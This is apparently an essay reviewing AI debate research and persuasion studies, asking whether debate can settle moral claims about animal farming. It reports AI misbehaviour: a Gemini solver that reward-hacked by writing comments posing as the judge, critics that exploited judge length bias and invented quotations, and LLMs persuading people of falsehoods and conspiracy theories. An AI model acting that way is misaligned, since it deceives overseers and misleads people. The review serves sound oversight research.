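Debate is unfair on some questions because one side needs a longer argument. Suppose a farm is acceptable only if all ten of its sheds are clean, each shed has a 50% chance of being clean, and all ten are in fact clean. If the farm's defender has time to show only five, the judge will think there is a 1 in 32 chance that the other five are clean too, so the critic can win without mentioning the sheds. On other questions, the judge changes sides with every new fact, so whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater may also be able to waste the opponent's time. For example, the critic mentions that the farm failed an inspection, and the defender has to use a turn explaining that the inspector later withdrew the report.

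Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence, so that its weight doesn't depend on which other facts have come out. The weights then add up (as logarithms of the odds), and each side does best by using its strongest evidence. Any error in the verdict comes from a difference in weight between the evidence the two sides had to leave out. Debate can also get close to the truth quickly if most facts can make only a small difference. In one version, where each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before, 100 rounds are enough to bring the judge within about a thousandth of the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

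Moral considerations may not add up so neatly. A hen's good life might count in favour of the farm, or it might make killing her worse.

All of this also depends on the judge's starting probabilities. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges for future work, but the effect is easy to calculate when the evidence is independent. Suppose a judge who starts, correctly, at even odds would finish at 4 to 1 in favour of a claim. A judge who starts at 1 to 9 would finish the same debate at 4 to 9, or about 31%, and reject the claim. Ethics has no agreed starting odds, so it is hard to say which judge is biased.

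According to Kovařík and Carey, if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Anyone can check for this without knowing the right answer. But the biased judge would pass this test, because independent evidence adds up to the same total in any order.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The original theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer without either debater knowing where the mistake was. The honest debater was sure that there was one, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

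They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some point X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number. If she guesses, her opponent splits the range she picked in two, and she has to guess again.

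Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because arguments of this shape look suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to spot. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the subclaim supports his answer, then repeats this many times. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps helps little, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to be wrong only if many of their steps are.

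This is a familiar situation in moral philosophy. Suppose a philosopher uses forty plausible premises to derive the conclusion that a painless death is never bad for an animal. A critic may be right to think the conclusion is false without knowing which premise to reject, but to the judge she will sound just like someone being stubborn. The farmhand who has watched pigs for thirty years has a related problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being confident of something even if they couldn't give a layperson a step-by-step argument for it in any reasonable time.

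### Checking one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater sets out a complete argument, the other points to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of questions the judge must answer doesn't grow with the length of the argument. However, the rules only work if there is a complete argument that people could check given enough time. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this argument can be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

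The theory represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The right answer to the whole problem is whatever follows from the oracle's answers, so within the theory the oracle can't be mistaken. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If debater B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

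That may be a reasonable way to judge the methods of a study, at least if the raters know some statistics. But if the question is whether it is all right to kill a hen painlessly, A wins by correctly predicting how many raters will say yes, which is a fact about the raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. More recent work, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, still takes the answer to each question as given.

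In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to deal with hidden flaws without making anyone write out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one.

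Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. If neither debater knows which one, Bob can say that each range is 99% likely to be empty but that one of them isn't, so her claim is false. Alice gains very little by disputing his figures, because whichever range she picks is probably empty, in which case his estimate is off by only one percentage point.

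An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has an argument that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. They had to correct their first definition of it, which had led to an error in the main theorem. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, most of the studies still support it after someone discovers serious flaws in nine of the 40. But a proof with 100 steps fails if a single step is false, so Bob can defeat even a correct proof by being slightly doubtful about every step. The rules therefore reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. A moral view that depends on one long chain of reasoning could lose under these rules and still be correct.

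Stability wouldn't help with the disagreement between Ruth and Carl. It limits the damage from small errors in Bob's estimates, but in the last round the rules compare those estimates with the judge's own answer, whatever it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they would like to see rules that reduce systematic errors in human judgment, which theirs don't address. Their guarantee is also an average over many questions. It implies that the rewards will push debaters towards correct answers during training, but not that the judge will be right in any particular debate. Someone who cares about the farming claim may have only one debate to go on.

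### What a perfect debate would be worth

Suppose that in a debate about farming, the debaters miss nothing, they have time to bring out every relevant fact, and no flaw stays hidden. The result is then the verdict this judge would reach after hearing the best arguments on both sides. That is better than a snap judgment, because Carl may never have thought about breeding people for their kidneys and may have false beliefs about what happens on farms.

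How strongly the verdict supports or undermines the claim depends on how reliable the base judgments are. Suppose the only unsettled question is whether killing the hen is wrong, and the farming claim is correct if and only if it is. Ben starts 50% confident in the claim, and thinks judges like Ruth get such questions right 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. If the claim survives a perfect debate before Ruth, he should become 70% confident in it. More skilful debaters couldn't raise that figure, and he could have learned just as much by asking Ruth about the hen. If he thinks judges like her do no better than chance, he should stay at 50%.

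The theory doesn't supply that 70%, or any other figure for how reliable people's base judgments are. A constructivist might say that Ben doesn't need such a figure, but would still have to say whether Ruth's verdict or Carl's makes a moral claim correct.

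## AI debates on questions with known answers

Experimenters can measure how often real judges reach the right verdict, which no theorem establishes. They choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the judge, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after a debate. Most also run a comparison called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and no opponent replies. If judges do just as well with a lone adviser, the opponent has not made them more accurate.

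### A text the judge can't see

The earliest experiments, in 2022, gave people one or two rounds of argument to help them answer questions about long stories, and found no clear benefit. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, with judges who couldn't read the story. *Arguing for the truth* explains that these judges had to rely on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Some of the judges' mistakes were probably avoidable, since two of the researchers judged 36 debates between people and got all of them right. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

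In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped judges when the debaters were LLMs. According to the summary in *Debate simulation*, LLM judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% without help, while human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, but making a lone adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

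The debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and this mattered a great deal. Suppose the question is why a character sold the family farm. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. The debater with the right answer can quote a letter from the bank, and the opponent can dispute what the letter means but can't quote one that isn't in the story. The debate gives the judge evidence, and more of it usually supports the true answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from assessing it better.

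*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did little better on these tasks than asking the judge for an answer. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

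Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. In many experiments, the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If the adviser always argued for the answer it thought was right, a judge might do well just by trusting it. In the 2024 paper's results, after a coding error was fixed, weak judges did better with an adviser who chose its own answer than with a debate in which one side chose. It therefore helps to look at how much judges improve during a debate, as well as how they compare with judges who had only one adviser.

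### Judges with opinions to defend

People who judge a debate about farming usually have an opinion already. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 34 who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges then assessed specific claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

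Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources that included both scientific papers and misinformation. The judges could ask questions but had no access to the sources. These are the shares of correct verdicts before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

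Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The paper emphasises that mainstream judges benefited most, scoring 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

When a judge started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with a lone adviser (consultancy) but only 9% of debates, where the adviser faced an opponent.

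The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy slightly. All 68 judges took part in consultancy, but the researchers chose only 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully, and less thoughtful judges might have gained less from debate. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

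### 507 human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments, and the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of those experiments. The judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to assume that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

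In the end the judges were only about eight points better than a coin, though the improvement was statistically significant and debate corrected many more beliefs than it spoiled. Consultancy left accuracy about where it was, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but made people more confident. (Those judges had started ten points higher, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched.)

In another experiment, people watched a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing. If what people learn from a debate does help them judge related claims, that would matter for ethics, because someone who changes her mind about how to treat chickens should also reconsider how to treat ducks.

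Judges who felt sure after a debate were right more often. After people saw a debate about the claim they were judging, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct. They rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for just over a quarter of these verdicts, and 75% of those were correct.

Among the LLM judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy didn't change significantly for most of the others. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned many of the facts in training, so the debates added little new information.

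They also instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. After debates, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and copies with the false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%, so each group moved further in the direction it already leaned. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief did better, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to know how much these results reveal about belief, because the models were told both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that ignored a good argument might just have been following the first instruction.

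### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of groups of people who watched a debate, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion among LLMs can make their answers less accurate. In panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, while judges in the majority changed theirs 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, more than half of the judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

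Correct dissenters gave in more often than incorrect ones. In the three-judge panels, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, compared with 17.7% of incorrect ones. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Lack of confidence doesn't seem to explain this, because in the three-judge panels the correct minority judges were slightly more confident than the incorrect ones. After adjusting for confidence, though, the difference in how often they gave in was small enough in those panels to be due to chance. Perhaps the false answers were more persuasive, or perhaps a model that has been told to believe something false is less likely to abandon it. In panels made up of different models with different personas, however, incorrect minorities gave in more often than correct ones, by 27.8% to 11.1% in panels of seven.

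In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion about debates without a judge, in which several models see each other's answers and revise their own. Across seven benchmarks, a majority vote alone produced most of the improvement that had been credited to debate. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of the process, exchanging answers does not change how strongly the models believe the right answer on average, because shifts towards it and away from it cancel out.

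So if a panel starts out two to one in favour of the farming claim and becomes unanimous after discussion, the third person may have changed her mind only because she was outnumbered.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines why debate helps some judges and not others. In each of five pairings, a stronger model tried to solve a programming problem or a grid puzzle, another copy of it said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. The judge saw the whole problem, and neither debater had to defend an answer it believed was wrong.

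Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Without a critic, one of these judges did its own checking in at least 67% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 31% or less.

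A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, objected to how the study scored judges. The measure averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, and it favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. But in the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate, and rejected right ones about as often as before. If debate had only made them more inclined to reject, they would have rejected more right solutions too.

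Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts. If this holds more generally, a view that has survived ten rounds with one critic may not have been tested much harder than a view that has survived a single round.

### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems as well as question them. In reinforcement learning, a model gives many answers, each of which is scored, and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. If another model does the scoring, the first may learn to get high scores without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

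Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic would prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which stayed the same throughout training, judged whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which gained whatever points the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

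Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by adding comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. It was doing this about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments became less thorough, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less correlated with correctness. As a result, the solver's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

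Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or 45%. Kenton and colleagues regard the stability as more important, because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when its accuracy had started to fall.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers got good results only after limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. They think that models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar study that year, by Wells and colleagues, solvers became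 more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Allowing the solver to reply made the judge more reliable. The critic's instructions had little effect on its behaviour. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack almost everything, because it was scored on its attacks.

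In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it made slow progress.

### Do the gains carry over to ethics?

Every question in these experiments had a right answer that someone knew. The judges could usually also check a quotation, a published finding or a line of working instead of relying on the debaters' confidence. It isn't obvious that a moral debate offers the same.

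One reason to expect similar gains in ethics is that the judges didn't have the answers. A person hearing about supersonic airliners for the first time can't look anything up and has to decide which side has the better argument. Ruth is in much the same position when she listens to a debate about farming. If people can often pick out the better argument without an answer key, the lack of one in ethics doesn't show that they can't do so there.

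Moral disputes also involve many factual claims. Someone may accept free-range farming because he thinks the hens live out their natural lives, and change his mind when he learns how young they are killed. He may be reluctant to believe this if he likes eggs, but the COVID-19 sceptics also felt strongly about the subject they were judging, and debate helped them as much as it helped anyone else.

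A judge can also check some moral reasoning. The organ-farm reply lets her see that an argument proves too much, even if she doesn't know whether farming is wrong. A debate might also help Ruth with the moral question itself by raising cases she would otherwise miss.

The main argument against applying these results to ethics is that the true side had an advantage in these experiments that it may not have in moral debates. The debaters had read the story, had sources to cite, knew the facts from their training, or could work out the answer, so whoever defended the truth had more to show the judge. In a debate over whether killing the hen is wrong, both sides can show Carl only the writings of people who disagreed with each other.

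It is also unclear how a judge would check a critic's claim about the hen. The weak judges who benefited from debate ran their own tests on a program or a puzzle, whereas Ruth and Carl can only think about the hen again. It is hard to say whether their critic is better than they are at recognising moral mistakes, because the researchers found this out about their own critics by looking at the right answers, which Ruth and Carl don't have.

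Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive or flattering arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats the idea that debate will help with fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis and does not test it.

It seems reasonable to expect debate to improve the factual and logical parts of a moral judgment, but less reasonable to assume it improves the rest. Suppose Ruth's view of a farm depends on one factual question and one moral question. Her chance of being right about the facts is 63% before a debate and 70% afterwards, much like the judges in the COVID-19 study. If her chance of being right about the moral question stays at 60%, and the two are independent, her chance of being right about both rises from about 38% to 42%. If everyone already agreed about the facts, the debate might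 not improve her chances at all.

A defender of debate could object that the 60% need not stay fixed. Ruth may change her mind about the hen after hearing about the kidneys, and the change may well be for the better. But these experiments can't show that it is, because the researchers measured improvement against answers they already had.

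## When persuasion and truth come apart

In most of those experiments, judges improved because the side with the right answer had more evidence to show them. Researchers can measure how much being right helps a persuader by assigning some people to argue for the truth and others for a falsehood.

### Measuring a truth advantage

A truth advantage is how much more persuasive it is to argue for a true claim than for a false one. To measure it, a researcher chooses questions with known answers, randomly assigns each persuader to argue for a right or wrong answer, and compares how often the two groups succeed. If persuaders chose their own sides, the well-informed ones would tend to choose the truth, and they might win because they were well informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz that used this design. Persuaders earned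 money when they got quiz-takers to choose the answer they were arguing for, and quiz-takers earned money for right answers.

Some similar-looking measures of deception don't isolate the effect of truth. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a small LLM explained a true answer neutrally, another defended a false answer forcefully, and a third judged between them. The "persuasion override rate" is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second version gives more weight to confident verdicts. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, each with confidence 0.9, and right on the other seven, each with confidence 0.5. The simple rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 2.7 divided by 6.2, or about 44%.

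The weighting is useful because a confident mistake usually does more harm than a hesitant one. But the false answer always had the more forceful advocate and the true side never got to reply, so the rate mixes the effect of style with the effect of truth. Separating the two would require forceful defences of true answers too.

### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser with a good or bad record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued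 for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, and the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. The adviser persuaded 95% of people on that question if it had been right the previous four times, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, which was the same except that nobody learned the right answers, it persuaded 90% and 89% respectively.

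The third experiment assigned this feedback at random and made the last conversation harder by having the adviser argue against a right answer in which people were, on average, 95% confident. With feedback, the adviser changed their minds 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got no feedback therefore showed no sign of having learned to distrust an adviser that had always been wrong.

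In the second experiment, people rated the consistently wrong adviser as making incorrect statements more often than the consistently right one, but they followed its advice just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

Feedback on whether a speaker was right is often late or hard to interpret, and on some political and interpersonal questions it never comes. Moral questions are usually like this. Suppose Ruth has heard the same speaker on hunting, zoos, fur and leather, and the speaker was wrong each time. Nobody can show her that the speaker was wrong, so she may trust the speaker just as much about farming. She can check some of the speaker's factual claims, such as how long hens live, but someone who gets those facts right may still be unreliable on whether killing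 hens is wrong.

Jones and colleagues are not sure that their results extend to ethics, where people often hold strong views that are part of their identity. Jones and colleagues also didn't pay participants for right answers. Ruth may therefore be harder to persuade about farming than about billiard balls. That would protect her from bad arguments but might also keep her from accepting good ones.

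### When being right helped

People trust an adviser more when it has just been right four times, which can distort a comparison of how persuasive true and false claims are. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the conversations in which the truth of the adviser's claim was independent of its record. In these conversations, LLMs persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

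The advantage of true arguments over false ones depended heavily on how confident people were. It was an estimated one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. The increase came from people who had the right answer. False arguments persuaded 82% of them when they were 50% confident but only 60% when they were 90% confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, confidence made less difference, and true arguments persuaded 83% of them at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%.

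Confidence alone can't explain this, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Conversation seems to have helped. In part of the third experiment, some participants received a message that named an answer but gave no argument. Without feedback, people who disagreed with the message accepted it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%.

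A conversation can expose a falsehood. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is on which day it is half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. LLMs that had to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. Across all four experiments, LLMs conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. They never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions, though. Some moral views also prove untenable when someone works through their implications. But neither the view that it is all right to kill a hen painlessly nor the view that it is wrong obviously contradicts itself.

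The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, and participants got feedback. People succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Suppose Ben learns only that a persuader, assigned by coin toss to argue for the truth or a falsehood, won someone over. Given these success rates, he should be 66% confident that the claim was true if the persuader was human, but only 55% if it was GPT-5.

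Some of this advantage may come from arguing for what one already believes. The human persuaders did worst, succeeding 26% of the time, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected. For an LLM, the true answer is usually also the one it would give if asked directly, so the experiments can't separate the effect of defending the truth from the effect of defending what it already favours. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that LLMs are more persuasive on subjective questions when they defend the side they already favour. In people, belief can't be the whole explanation, because those arguing for the truth did about as well if they had first got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%).

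Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the claim "people should not eat animal products" to illustrate how persuasion and truth can differ. If judges tend to settle on one side after reading a debate between two copies of the same LLM, that side may have the better case, or training may have biased the model toward it. Using the same model on both sides makes the debaters look equally skilled, but it doesn't ensure that the model defends both views equally well. Repeating the debate with a model that leans the other way would help distinguish these explanations.

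### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well an LLM could persuade people for or against conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the LLM to argue for or against that theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false, so arguing against a theory usually meant arguing for the truth.

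A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. With its normal safeguards, the model raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant for either version. In both studies, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them.

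Arguments for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In a further study with newer models, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, whereas arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. If so, a judge who has to defend her verdict in public might be harder to fool, though the study didn't test this.

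When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its promotion of conspiracies raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without the instruction, while its debunking still lowered belief by roughly the same amount as before, 11.0 points. Sometimes it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people without lying. In the studies without the instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. Similarly, checking each statement wouldn't expose a farm's defender who truthfully says that the hens are safe from foxes, that a vet visits weekly and that the farm passed its last inspection, but leaves out how young the hens are when they die.

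Afterwards, the researchers told people who had heard false claims from the LLM that it had misled them, and another copy of the LLM rebutted those claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So the effect was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately and from the people running the study. In a debate, two advocates accuse each other of misleading the judge, and neither has the researchers' authority.

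### How much a persuader can say

Political questions are closer to the farming claim, because facts bear on them but don't settle them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

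The more facts the models offered, the less accurate they tended to be. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

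A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the LLMs still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more. Coaching the debaters with the system that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but limiting the LLM to short messages at human speed did. Normally the LLM wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

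Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

These studies can't measure whether correct conclusions gain more support, because nobody knows which policies are correct. They do show that a position can gain support because its defender produces more material. If an LLM defends the farming claim against a human critic, the claim may survive mainly because the LLM writes faster. Equal limits on time and length would remove some of this advantage.

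Asking the judge again later might also help. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the LLMs' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people can forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a verdict that doesn't last wasn't necessarily wrong.

### Rhetoric when someone can reply

Almost none of these persuaders had an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs debate who was guilty in four detective stories. The researchers knew the culprit, but the judges did not. One LLM accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers gave both the same evidence and told them not to invent any. In most of the debates, one side also used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length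 or fallacious reasoning. Sometimes this was the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the opponent could reply. If half the judges would otherwise have chosen a particular suspect, about 59% would do so when the accuser used these techniques.

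The study doesn't show which of the four techniques was responsible. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The result may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six LLM judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The researchers told the debaters to use these techniques, so the study doesn't show whether training would lead models to adopt them.

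Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so these figures come from two different pairs of stories. The gap may reflect a large order effect, meaning a change in verdict caused only by the order of presentation, or one pair of stories may just have been easier.

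People who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the manipulation may have led them to discount it. But people were asked which side was manipulative after they gave their verdicts, and they may be quicker to see manipulation in a side they have already rejected. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Ruth could look for physical evidence about conditions in a shed, but such evidence can't show whether killing the hen is wrong.

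### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared true and false claims directly gave very different results:

| Persuader and listener | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, listener 50% confident (Jones and colleagues) | 83% won over | 82% won over |
| LLM, listener 90% confident (Jones and colleagues) | 77% won over | 60% won over |
| Human, mostly confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 65% won over | 33% won over |
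| GPT-5, mostly confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 78% won over | 63% won over |
| GPT-4o, unsure listeners (Costello and colleagues) | 12.9-point shift | 11.9-point shift |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate, unsure listeners (Costello and colleagues) | 11.0-point shift | 4.6-point shift |

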